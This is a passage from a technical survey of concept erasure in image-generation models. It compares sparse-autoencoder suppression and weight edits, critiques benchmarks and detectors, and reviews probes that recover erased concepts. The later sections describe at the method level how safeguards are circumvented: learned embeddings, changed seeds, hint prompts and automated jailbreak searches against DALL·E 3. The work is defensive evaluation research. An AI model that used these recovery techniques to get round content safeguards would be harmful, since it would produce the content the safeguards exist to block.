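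Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one such network for objects and another for artistic styles, each on one cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion. The block's output has 16 × 16 positions with 1,280 numbers each. For the numbers x at one position, the autoencoder computes:

z = TopK(A(x − b)), then x̂ = Bz + b

The matrix A turns the 1,280 numbers into 20,480 feature values, and TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. B rebuilds the original numbers as a weighted sum of 32 feature directions. Training adjusts A, B and b to minimise the error ‖x − x̂‖², with an extra term that discourages unused features. Training took 28 hours for objects and 59 for styles on one graphics card, and the rebuilt activations still missed 18–20% of the variation in the originals. SAeUron adds this missing part back so that every picture keeps it.

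Nobody tells the autoencoder which feature means what. To find the features for a concept, Cywiński and Deja run the model on prompts with and without it, and give each feature a score:

score = (feature's mean value with the concept / sum of all features' means) − (the same ratio without the concept)

If a feature averages 2 out of a total of 40 when there is a cat, and 0.1 out of 50 otherwise, its score is 0.05 − 0.002 = 0.048. Dividing by the totals prevents features that are active for everything from dominating. Very few features score highly. SAeUron uses one feature per style at each step and about two per object. Before suppressing a feature, a developer can also check where in the picture it is active. The butterfly features, for example, were active on the butterfly whatever the picture's style.

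To suppress the concept, the program looks for chosen features that exceed their overall average. It multiplies each one's value by the feature's mean for the concept and by a negative number. For a value of 3, a mean of 2 and a multiplier of −1, the new value is −6. This pushes the activations away from the concept, a stronger intervention than setting the feature to zero. Cywiński and Deja used a multiplier of −1 for all styles but tuned it separately for each object, from −1 for flames to −30 for cats.

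Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on 50 styles and 20 objects. It removed the target style in 97% of cases, and a classifier still recognised other styles and the objects about 98% of the time. It did worse on objects, removing 84% of them, with 90% recognition for other objects and 77% for styles, and SalUn did better overall. The autoencoder's training data also has to include the concept. When they trained an autoencoder on half of the styles, SAeUron removed only 51% of the others.

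### Why features are better for detecting than for steering

In later tests, SAeUron often spoiled the picture. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to check for artifacts, such as grey blobs or ghostly outlines, and reported them in 57% of SAeUron's pictures and 2% of the original model's. The same team had worked on *SAEmnesia* (2025), which trains the autoencoder with labels so that each concept gets its own feature. It produced artifacts in 50% of pictures. The true rate may be higher, because on a sample of 150 pictures, the vision-language model found artifacts in 40% of SAEmnesia's output and human judges found them in 91%.

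Large negative multipliers appear to be the cause. With a typical multiplier, 28% of SAeUron's altered activations fell outside the model's normal range, so the later layers received inputs unlike any they were trained on.

In a nudity test on the I2P prompts, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 212 with SLD at its medium setting, 47 with SAEmnesia and 18 with SAeUron. But 98% of SAEmnesia's pictures in this test had artifacts, so its count may be low partly because the detector can't find bodies in ruined pictures.

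Cassano and colleagues suggest using the features only to find the concept. Wherever a feature for the concept is active, their program replaces the activations at that position and its neighbours with those from a randomly chosen position elsewhere in the same picture. For SAeUron, this cut artifacts from 57% to 16%, while object removal fell only slightly, from 87% to 85%. However, artifacts stayed at 31% when the target was people, the most important target for many safety uses.

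It is less clear how well SAeUron resists attacks. Cywiński and Deja report almost no loss for styles. For objects, Cassano and colleagues found that the share of pictures without the target fell from 84% to 34% under attack. Cywiński and Deja had seen a similar drop and attributed it to the classifier. They argue that SAeUron leaves nothing recognisable in the object's place, so the classifier assigns an arbitrary label, and the attack counts as successful once a label happens to match the target. This is plausible, because a random label among 20 objects would match 5% of the time, but at least one match would occur 87% of the time over the attack's 40 attempts if the labels were independent. A separate measure of how closely the pictures resembled the target also barely changed.

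### Moving the correction into the weights

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, used sparse autoencoders to edit the model's weights permanently. The edited model runs without an autoencoder.

It starts with four public autoencoders, each trained on a different block of the fast model SDXL-Turbo. The program uses a score like SAeUron's to find the block with the feature most relevant to the concept, then selects every feature in that block that scores at least a fifth as high. Suppressing a single feature was enough to remove nudity, but no single feature was enough to remove churches. The program multiplies the top feature by a negative number between −5 and −9 and the others by proportionally less. It then calculates what the block would have produced with these changes and trains the block to produce that instead. It also trains the block on examples without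 the concept, to keep everything else unchanged. The program records the block's inputs and outputs in advance, so it can train the block without running the rest of the model. Training takes about 11 minutes.

Xiahou and colleagues report these results for one-step generation on SDXL-Turbo:

| Method | Nudity removed | Van Gogh's style removed | Churches removed | Parachutes removed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
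| No erasure | 7% | 58% | 2% | 2% | – |
| SAeUron | 14% | 77% | 50% | 34% | 27.9 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 94% | 96% | 84% | 46% | 29.8 |

The 58% for Van Gogh's style without any erasure shows that the classifier often fails to recognise the style. SAeUron was not designed for SDXL-Turbo, so its poor results may partly reflect the adaptation. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it removed slightly more than Concept Acupuncturist (97% against 95%) but did far more damage to unrelated pictures, with an FID of 267 against 82. When prompted for nudity, a model edited with Concept Acupuncturist sometimes leaves out the person altogether, because the training gives it no clothed alternative to draw.

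### When it matters that the safeguard is removable

Methods that leave the weights unchanged suit a company that runs the model on its own servers. The company can correct a mistake in minutes by changing a setting, and can apply different rules to a children's app and a medical illustrator. Yoon and colleagues also suggest letting users choose what to avoid, since someone with post-traumatic stress may find pictures of skyscrapers or the deep sea distressing. Ordinary users can only send prompts, so they cannot switch the safeguard off. The safeguard's usefulness then depends on how well it handles indirect and adversarial prompts and how often it spoils harmless pictures.

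The extra time and money that suppression requires should rarely decide whether to use it instead of a permanent edit. Xiahou and colleagues found that SAFREE added 14% to the time per picture on SDXL-Turbo and SAeUron added 73%, although Cywiński and Deja had measured only 10% for SAeUron on Stable Diffusion. Xiahou and colleagues put the cost of three such methods at $110 to $960 per million pictures, or at most a tenth of a cent per picture. A permanent edit becomes more attractive at very large volumes or when small delays matter.

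These safeguards cannot secure an open-weight release because, like filters, they are separate from the model, and anyone who has the weights can leave them out. They are still useful to a business that downloads the model and wants to comply with its licence. SafeRedir suits this use well because it is small and transfers easily.

A developer can also combine the two approaches. Adding SafeRedir to models that other methods had already edited reduced the success rate of attacks meant to produce nudity by 44 percentage points on average. The module could catch some of what the edit missed while the model ran on a company's servers, and the edit would remain if the weights leaked.

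### Does this count as unlearning?

Researchers disagree about whether to call this unlearning. Liu and colleagues use the term for SafeRedir and define it by a system's output. For an unsafe prompt, the system must produce none of the pictures that the original model could have produced, and for a safe prompt, its pictures must stay nearly the same. An ordinary output filter that replaced every unsafe picture with a blank one would also meet this definition, although hardly anyone would say that the model had unlearned anything. Cywiński and Deja instead cite the 2015 paper that introduced machine unlearning, which proposed rewriting a model as a sum of separate parts so that a developer could block some of them.

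Yoon and colleagues mostly contrast SAFREE with unlearning. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) notes that methods based on sparse autoencoders do not encode the forgetting in the model's parameters, but still calls them unlearning. The term fits SLD worst, because SLD can steer away from unsafe content only if the model has learned what that content looks like. For that reason, Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such content from the training data.

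SLD, SAFREE, SafeRedir and SAeUron leave the model's weights unchanged, so any claim about what the model can no longer draw applies only while the extra step is running. "Suppression during generation" would be a more accurate name for all of these methods than "unlearning". Changing the weights does not guarantee that a concept is gone either, but it does change the model that people download.

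## Measuring how often the unwanted content still appears

Most of the results so far, including the attack success rates, come from running a list of prompts and counting how often a detector finds the target concept. Some choices in setting up these tests change the result as much as switching erasure methods.

### The prompts

I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) is a set of 4,703 prompts. Schramowski and colleagues compiled it by searching Lexica, a website that shows AI-generated pictures with their prompts, for 26 words and phrases linked to unsafe content. They kept the first 250 prompts for each search term and removed duplicates. Because real users wrote these prompts, few are crude, and an automatic scorer rated only 1.5% as clearly offensive.

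Most I2P prompts don't produce nudity even in an unedited model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generated one picture per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had three people label each one. They found nudity in 15.5% of the pictures, violence in 10.1% and horror in 20.7%. An edited model that produces nudity for 6% of the prompts may sound nearly clean, but it still produces about 40% as much as before. Chen and colleagues therefore report the reduction relative to the original model:

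erasure proportion = (N₀ − N) / N₀

The erasure proportion is (N₀ − N)/N₀, where N₀ is the number of pictures with the target concept before erasure and N is the number afterwards. If the count falls from 730 to 292, the erasure proportion is 60%. A negative value means the edited model produces more pictures with the concept than the original did.

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, doubt that I2P is a good test, because few of its prompts lead to unsafe pictures. They had a language model list attributes of each kind of unsafe content, such as "war" or "murder" for violence, and write prompts that combine up to three of them. The same detector found unsafe content in 34% of the unedited model's pictures for I2P and in 65% for the new prompts. The methods also ranked differently. SLD was the best of seven on I2P, with 16% of pictures flagged, but came third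 on the new prompts, with 34%. The share flagged for UCE rose from 36% to 60%.

Offensive wording in a prompt is a poor predictor of unsafe pictures. Another of Chen and colleagues' prompt sets consists of 500 posts from the message board 4chan, all of which the scorer rated highly toxic. Only 23% of the resulting pictures were unsafe, the lowest share of any set, probably because many of the posts express opinions and describe nothing a model could draw. A set of 30 prompts made by filling in a template produced unsafe pictures 76% of the time. When Chen and colleagues used MACE to erase nudity, violence and horror together, the erasure proportion was 67% on the template prompts, 33% on I2P and 10% on the 4chan posts.

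### Pictures and prompts

A number called the seed determines the random noise from which a picture starts. If a test uses only one seed per prompt, the unwanted content may be absent by chance. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues took prompts that had produced no forbidden content with a benchmark's fixed seed and changed only the seed. The erased concept reappeared in up to 55% of the new pictures, depending on the erasure method. This required no search for a weakness, so an ordinary user could get the same result by repeating the prompt.

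With several pictures per prompt, researchers can count either the pictures that show the concept or the prompts that produce it at least once. If each picture has a probability q of showing the concept and the pictures are independent, the expected share of prompts that produce it at least once in k pictures is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each picture independently has a 5% chance of showing the unwanted content, 14% of prompts will produce it at least once with three pictures per prompt, 40% with ten and 79% with thirty. In practice, some prompts are much riskier than others, so the gap between the share of prompts and the share of pictures is usually smaller. Counting prompts makes sense for a user who keeps trying until something gets through, while counting pictures is better for estimating how much unwanted content a service produces. An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers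 explain which they counted and how many attempts each prompt had.

The size of the test also limits what a result of zero failures can show. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean result is still compatible with a true rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that makes a million pictures a day would produce 10,000 failures daily. The upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean trials. Ten pictures from each of 30 prompts provide less evidence than one picture from each of 300, because pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The calculation applies only to prompts like those in the test.

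### What counts as nudity

Most nudity tests use NudeNet, a small open-source model that detects exposed body parts and gives each one a confidence score. Researchers choose the minimum score that counts as a detection, and a higher threshold gives a lower count for the same pictures. The threshold is 0.45 in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), 0.6 in the test by Li, Xiong and colleagues, and 0.8 in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), which sets it high to avoid false alarms.

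Researchers also choose which body parts to count. Li, Xiong and colleagues count nine categories, including feet, armpits and bellies. The study *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* counts only breasts and genitals, male and female. *ScaleErasure* (2026), which concerns a newer kind of model that builds pictures from coarse to fine, gives the counts for every body part on I2P, so the two definitions can be compared on the same pictures:

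| Method | All nine categories | Breasts and genitals only |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 1,042 | 314 |
| ESD, layers outside cross-attention | 296 | 88 |
| RECE | 549 | 279 |
| UCE | 646 | 338 |
| SLD, medium | 744 | 210 |

UCE seems to remove 38% of the nudity when all nine categories are counted, but it adds 8% under the narrower definition. Armpits account for 381 of the 396 detections that disappeared, while detections of exposed female breasts rose from 283 to 303. SLD ranks worst of the four methods on the broad definition and second best on the narrow one. The narrow count is more relevant for most safety purposes.

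Chen and colleagues checked whether erasure concentrates on the right body parts. They took the proportion of breasts, genitals and buttocks erased and subtracted the proportion of feet, armpits and bellies erased. The best of 13 methods scored only 12 percentage points, and SalUn scored −6, so it removed a larger proportion of the harmless body parts than of the others.

NudeNet also flags pictures that contain no nudity. In *VisualErase* (2026), it flagged 36 of 118 pictures in which a stricter procedure found no recognisable explicit anatomy. The false alarms included blurred patches, armour, puppets and clothed people. On 83 labelled pictures, the stricter procedure had made no false alarms but had missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones. A strict standard helps researchers who want to show that their own method works, but these researchers fixed the thresholds in advance and used them for every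 method.

NudeNet doesn't detect violence or horror, and the alternatives vary widely in accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared several against their human labels. CLIP, as a classifier, found only 35% of the violent pictures, and a purpose-built safety classifier found 16% of the horror pictures. They chose a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a picture, because it matched the human labels best. It is also easy to adapt, since researchers only have to change the question.

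### Comparing detectors with human judgement

Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, collected human labels for about 1,300 pictures to find out how far such detectors can be trusted. The pictures came mainly from commercial image services. Each label was "no or weak violation", "borderline" or "explicit violation", and only the last counted as a violation. They then calculated two figures for each detector. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the detector flags. They compared NudeNet with Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had given a detailed written definition of nudity:

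| Source of the pictures | NudeNet precision | NudeNet recall | Gemini precision | Gemini recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 88% | 55% | 87% | 76% |
| OpenAI's DALL·E 3 | 67% | 8% | 67% | 70% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 | 71% | 24% | 68% | 71% |
| Google's Nano Banana 2 | 17% | 5% | 56% | 91% |

Suppose DALL·E 3 produces 1,000 pictures and 50 of them are violations. With a recall of 8%, NudeNet would find 4 of the 50. If its precision stayed at 67%, it would flag 6 pictures in total, and a researcher would report a violation rate of 0.6% instead of the true 5%.

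Precision would actually be lower, because it depends on how common violations are. They made up 53 of the 189 DALL·E 3 pictures in the calibration set, but only 50 of the 1,000 pictures in the example. The published figures imply that NudeNet wrongly flagged about 2 of the other 136 calibration pictures. At the same rate, it would wrongly flag about 14 of the 950 harmless pictures in the example. It would then flag 18 pictures, of which only 4 were violations. The reported rate would be 1.8%, still far below the true rate of 5%.

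Gemini has the opposite problem. By the same calculation, it would find 35 of the 50 violations but wrongly flag about 130 harmless pictures. The calculation probably overstates its false alarms, because the calibration set was deliberately built to include many pictures that Gemini had scored highly. Still, when violations are rare, people need to check even a good detector's flags, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did for their main results.

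NudeNet's very low recall on DALL·E 3 may not apply to Stable Diffusion. Any violation that reaches a DALL·E 3 user has already passed the service's output filter, so it is likely to be hard for another classifier to detect. An open-weight model running without filters produces more obvious nudity. But low recall weakens any claim of zero failures. If a detector finds only 8% of violations and flags none of 300 pictures, the true violation rate could still be about 12%.

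Kharlapenko and colleagues then rescored two published methods that search automatically for prompts that get past safeguards. The paper on FGPI, from the 2025 computer vision conference ICCV, reports a success rate of 86% on DALL·E 3. The paper on RPG-RT, from the 2025 machine learning conference NeurIPS, reports 31%. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran both methods again, scored the pictures in the original style, and then scored the same pictures with Gemini:

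| Method | Tested on | Original style of scoring | Rescored with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPI | FLUX.2 with a lenient filter | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%), or 2.9% of pictures |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 pictures (0.3%) |

Part of RPG-RT's drop comes from counting pictures instead of prompts. Three pictures can come from at most 3 of the 33 prompts, so the rescored rate by prompt would be at most 9%, still far below 52%. The pictures were not those from the original papers, and Kharlapenko and colleagues had to rebuild FGPI from its description because its code was unavailable. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the scoring than against the exact published rates. Both methods had learned from the outputs of weak detectors, which rewards prompts that fool the detector. Erasure researchers run a similar risk if they tune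 a method with the same detector they use to test it.

People also disagree about what counts as a violation. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity. On DALL·E 3 pictures, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. The labellers were members of the research team and had no detailed instructions or examples, so clearer rules might have improved agreement. But some pictures, such as one with a red liquid that could be blood or paint, are hard to judge under any rule.

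For these categories, Gemini's precision on DALL·E 3 was only about 50%. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore multiplied the share of flagged prompts by the precision in a labelled sample. For graphic violence, where precision was 53%, a flagged rate of 40% would become 21%. This corrects for false alarms but not for violations that Gemini missed. Researchers studying erased models could make the same correction by labelling a few hundred of their own pictures.

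### What the benchmarks found

A benchmark runs many methods with the same prompts and detector, which makes their results easier to compare. UnlearnCanvas, from 2024, covers ten methods but tests only artistic styles and objects, with a single prompt for each. It therefore provides no direct evidence about nudity or violence.

Moon and colleagues' Holistic Unlearning Benchmark is much broader. It tests seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 33 target concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters or other intellectual property, and three kinds of unsafe content. It uses 16,000 prompts per concept and covers six aspects: removal, how well pictures match their prompts, damage to related concepts, prompts in other languages, attack prompts, and the computing power required.

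Celebrities were much easier to remove than unsafe content. They appeared in 63% of the unedited model's pictures, and every method reduced this to less than 9%. Unsafe content fell from 65% of pictures to 27% with the best method, Receler, and to only 60% with UCE. With attack prompts, it appeared in 80% of the unedited model's pictures, 78% after UCE and 36% after MACE, which did best. Translating prompts could also weaken an erasure. After Concept Ablation, erased celebrities appeared in 2% of pictures for English prompts and 13% for prompts in five other languages.

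No method did best at everything. UCE had the best average rank because it did well on picture quality and on matching the prompt, but it came sixth of seven at removing the target. Anyone choosing a method for safety should look at the removal results separately.

The figures for unsafe content are somewhat uncertain because Moon and colleagues measured it with Q16, a classifier based on CLIP. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tested Q16 on 130 DALL·E 3 pictures, it found all 25 that showed graphic violence, but its precision was only 24%, so it must have flagged about 100 pictures. If it is similarly sensitive on Stable Diffusion pictures, some of the remaining 27% are false alarms. The differences between methods are probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

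In a NeurIPS 2025 study, Chen and colleagues focused on nudity, violence and horror. They tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, combining I2P with the 4chan posts, the templates and a second set from Lexica. First, they erased all three themes at once, giving each text-based method the same 14 keywords. SLD at its maximum setting had the highest erasure proportion, at 92%. AdvUnlearn had the highest among methods that change the weights, at 71%, while ESD had 5% to 8%.

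ESD's poor result is due more to the task than to the method. When Chen and colleagues used ESD to erase only "nudity", the version that trains the layers outside cross-attention removed 72% of the nudity on I2P. They suggest that methods of this kind need different settings for each concept. Most of the methods that change the weights had difficulty erasing horror, probably because it depends more on mood than on particular objects. When used to erase horror, MACE increased it by about 14% on I2P prompts.

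Chen and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, the version with the looser training-data filter. It produced only 12% less nudity than version 1.4 on I2P, and 4% less across all four prompt sets. That supports the suspicion that the looser filter removed little.

On attack prompts, SLD's maximum setting, AdvUnlearn and MACE each still removed more than 90% of the nudity. SLD's medium setting removed only 3%, compared with 68% on I2P. Chen and colleagues recommend AdvUnlearn and MACE when the risk of harmful prompts is high.

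*Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) introduced EraseEval, which tests whether a concept returns when the prompt only hints at it. In the paper's example, a model that had unlearned Van Gogh's style still produced it when asked for a painting of a starry night. A language model writes prompts that avoid the concept's name, and the researchers keep those that make the original model draw it. The edited model scores zero on a prompt if the concept appears. Otherwise, the score measures how similar its picture is to the original model's. Fuchi and Takagi tested 11 unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 18 concepts, none sexual or violent.

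Every method scored at least 0.93 out of 1 when prompts named an artist, but only 0.18 to 0.58 when they hinted at the artist. Celebrities and characters were usually harder to bring back with hints. Most methods erased tench (a fish), petrol pumps and golf balls, which belong to a set of objects that erasure studies often use, but many failed on cats, dogs or frogs. A high score on the usual objects may therefore mean only that those objects are easy to erase.

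EraseEval combines four scores, two of which measure damage to other concepts, by multiplying them and taking the fourth root. A zero on any one score therefore makes the overall score zero. The method that scored highest on prompts that hinted at a style received zero overall because it had ruined other pictures. Receler had the best overall score for objects, 0.877, from individual scores of 0.957, 0.659, 0.964 and 0.974. EraseEval used only five pictures per prompt, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

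The most recent of these benchmarks, *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), is a software library that anyone can extend. It combines 12 methods with nine measures, including three kinds of attack. All the methods run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 except SLD, which uses a safety-trained variant of it. The library saves the full settings with every result, which makes a test easier to repeat. A public website, the *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*, lists the scores for nudity, but it uses an earlier version of the software than the paper describes.

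The leaderboard ranks methods by a combination of safety and image quality. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights most closely linked to the target, ranks first, and MACE is a close second. ESD and two methods that intervene during generation had no failures on I2P or either of the two attacks listed, but they rank ninth, eleventh and twelfth because their image quality is poor.

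These rates seem to come from very small samples. On I2P, every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 pictures. For the two attacks, the spacing between rates suggests samples of about 10 and 12. A method with no failures in 10 trials could have a true failure rate as high as 26%, and on I2P the gap between the top two methods would be two pictures. The leaderboard is good enough to identify methods that clearly fail or ruin the model, but not to tell the best ones apart.

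Five methods appear in three of the benchmarks, and their results differ considerably:

| Method | Moon and colleagues: unsafe content removed | Chen and colleagues: three themes removed together | Chen and colleagues: nudity removed on I2P | Leaderboard: I2P pictures still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 48% | 58% | 68% | 2% |
| Concept Ablation | 32% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| ESD | 47% | 5% | 72% | 0% |
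| UCE | 7% | 26% | 49% | 6% |
| MACE | 47% | 34% | 65% | 4% |

Chen and colleagues used SLD at its medium setting and the version of ESD that trains the layers outside cross-attention. ESD is the best of the five in the last two columns but the worst when it has to erase three themes together. Concept Ablation does worse than SLD and MACE in every column, so that result is less likely to depend on a particular test. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested ten methods and found that most did poorly, especially at resisting attacks and preserving harmless content.

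The evidence is also narrow, because the benchmarks by Moon, Chen, Fuchi and Mansi and their colleagues all use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, or a close variant. Their rankings may not hold for FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. The eval-unlearn library can load other models, but its developers list only Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL in their plans for further support.

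## Testing whether the concept is gone or only hidden

An edited model that never draws the target concept in a benchmark may have lost the concept or may only have stopped responding to the benchmark's wording. To tell the difference, researchers use probes, which test for the concept without asking for it in plain words.

### Recovering concepts with an invented word

Pham, Marshall and colleagues changed how the field tests erasure with *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024). They tested all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023, including ESD, Concept Ablation, UCE, negative prompts and SLD, and recovered supposedly erased concepts with every method.

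Pham and colleagues suspected that the methods worked like a filter on the input. Developers had tested their models with the concept's name and similar prompts, so perhaps the models had changed only for those prompts. To check, Pham and colleagues took example pictures of each concept (6 for an artistic style and 30 for an object, for instance) and searched for an embedding that would make the edited model draw the concept. The embedding acts as an invented word, and the model's weights stay the same. This tests what someone who has the model's weights could do, since an ordinary customer can't enter an embedding.

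When prompts named the concept, all seven methods worked well. With the invented word, a classifier's average accuracy rose from 14% to 69% on the erased objects and from 13% to 67% on two erased celebrities. Fifty people rated how closely pictures matched an erased artist's style, and the average rose from 1.3 to 3.9 out of 5. The average count of exposed body parts rose from 26 to 171, compared with 100 for the unedited model. The count exceeded the unedited model's because Pham and colleagues had added the invented word to every I2P prompt, and most of those prompts don't normally produce nudity. It doesn't mean that the edited models contained more information about nudity than the original.

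Individual results vary widely around the averages. After erasure with ESD, the invented word brought back parachutes in 94% of pictures but golf balls in only 29%. SLD's maximum setting was the hardest to defeat, though it can change a picture completely.

To check whether the search might be teaching the model something new, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with every digit and one with a digit left out. The search worked much worse for the missing digit, and in Stable Diffusion it worked worse for concepts that the training data probably lacked. Embeddings found with an edited model also made the original model draw the same concept, so they did not depend only on quirks of the edit.

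Pham and colleagues explain the weakness with probabilities. The overall probability of a picture x is a sum over all possible inputs y:

P(x) = Σ P(x|y) P(y)

Erasure lowers P(x|y) for the concept's name and similar inputs, but leaves it high for many others. A better method would lower P(x), which sums over all inputs, but nobody can calculate that sum for a real model. Pham and colleagues recommended that developers at least test their methods by searching, as they did, for inputs that still produce the concept. RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO later made such a search part of the erasure itself.

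### Avoidance and removal

These results did not show what the edits had changed inside the model, or whether some methods removed concepts more thoroughly than others. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two accounts of how erasure might work. The team includes developers of ESD, UCE and the task vector method, so they were also testing their own work.

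In the first account, called guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with guidance. The prompt "dog" no longer pushes the picture toward dogs, but the model can still draw them if something else steers it toward them. In the second, called destruction-based removal, pictures of dogs become unlikely whatever the prompt. Guidance still pushes the picture toward dogs, but the model draws the nearest thing it can.

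If a model edited to remove dogs only avoids them, unusual inputs or visual cues should still produce them, and the edit should do little harm to other concepts. The prompt "dog" should produce varied pictures, much like those the model makes with no prompt. If the model has lost the concept, no probe should recover it. The prompt should then produce the same substitute each time, perhaps another animal, and the edit is more likely to harm related concepts.

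Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten objects, nine of them from the set that Gandikota and colleagues had used, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The full study used more than 100,000 pictures. The preprint reports how often a classifier recognised the erased concept under each probe, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts:

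| Method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Optimised prompt | Added noise | Finishing a picture, 5 steps done | Finishing a picture, 10 steps done | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
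| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

Papernotes' unofficial summary of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* lists the same figures for UCE and STEREO.

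### Optimised inputs

With plain prompts, UCE and STEREO have similar rates, 4.4% and 0.0%. A learned embedding, found much as in the 2024 study, raises UCE's rate to 71.2% but STEREO's only to 6.3%. STEREO was trained against this kind of search, so the test favors it.

STEREO is robust, but it also makes the model worse at drawing unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised these in 52.8% of STEREO's pictures, compared with 75.0% of UCE's. A general loss of quality would also make a recovered concept harder to recognise, but it can't explain the whole difference between the two methods. With UCE, the classifier recognised the recovered concept about 95% as often as unrelated ones. The same ratio for STEREO would give a recovery rate of about 50%, far above the 6.3% that Lu and colleagues measured.

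The size of these effects depends on the set-up. Pham and colleagues recovered ESD-u's targets in 60% of pictures, nearly twice the rate in the newer study, even though the two studies' sets of ten objects differed in only one object.

### Visual context

Two probes give the model part of a picture. In the first, called inpainting, the model fills in a blank square in the middle of a picture of the erased concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures for every method, compared with 78% for the unedited model. These figures are weak evidence about whether the concept is gone, because the square covered only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier could often recognise the concept from the rest.

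Lu and colleagues therefore also used CLIP to measure how well the filled-in square alone matched the concept's name. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. ESD-u did slightly better than gradient ascent on this measure, but worse on every probe in the table. The model edited with a task vector had resisted the learned embedding well, but it still filled in a recognisable piece of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

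In the second probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finishes the image. The image is still mostly noise after five steps, but the model edited with UCE turned it into the erased object 43% of the time. The model edited with STEREO did so only 3% of the time after five steps, but 21% after ten.

### A different path from noise to picture

Another probe keeps the ordinary prompt and adds random noise while the model makes the picture. If the edit has only steered the model away from a concept it can still draw, the noise may push it back toward that concept. With ESD-u, this brought back the erased objects in 28% of cases, compared with 17% for the optimised prompts.

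The noise figures aren't directly comparable with those for plain prompts, because Lu and colleagues made 24 pictures for each prompt and used CLIP to choose the one closest to the concept. If each picture had an independent 1% chance of showing the concept and CLIP always found it, the rate would be 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21%. The extra noise also didn't cause all of the recovery. UCE's rate was already 18% with a standard procedure that adds some randomness at each step, compared with 22% for the noise probe.

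For the published version, Lu and colleagues added a probe that trains a small classifier to recognise the concept in unfinished latents, then uses it to push each latent toward the concept. According to a summary on Papernotes, this recovered the concept in 46% of UCE's pictures and 6% of STEREO's. Adding noise as well raised the rates to 76% and 20%. These figures are provisional because they come from the summary. If they are right, STEREO's 1% rate with noise alone was a poor guide to its result against the combination.

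### Watching the concept disappear

In the last probe, Lu and colleagues tracked erasure by editing models with increasing strength, prompting each for the target concept, and measuring how much the resulting pictures differed from the original model's. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the difference grew steadily and the pictures tended to settle on one substitute. With ESD, the difference soon stopped growing much and the pictures became more varied, as the avoidance account predicts.

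This probe gives weaker evidence than the others because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, a model that merely avoids a concept can also produce a consistent substitute. Concept Ablation, for example, trains a model to draw an ordinary cat in place of Grumpy Cat.

### Why a method can pass one test and fail another

UCE and both versions of ESD fit the avoidance account well, and gradient ascent comes closest to removal. In their published abstract, Lu and colleagues describe removal more cautiously, as an edit that makes the model less likely to generate the concept, "potentially removing it entirely". They conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

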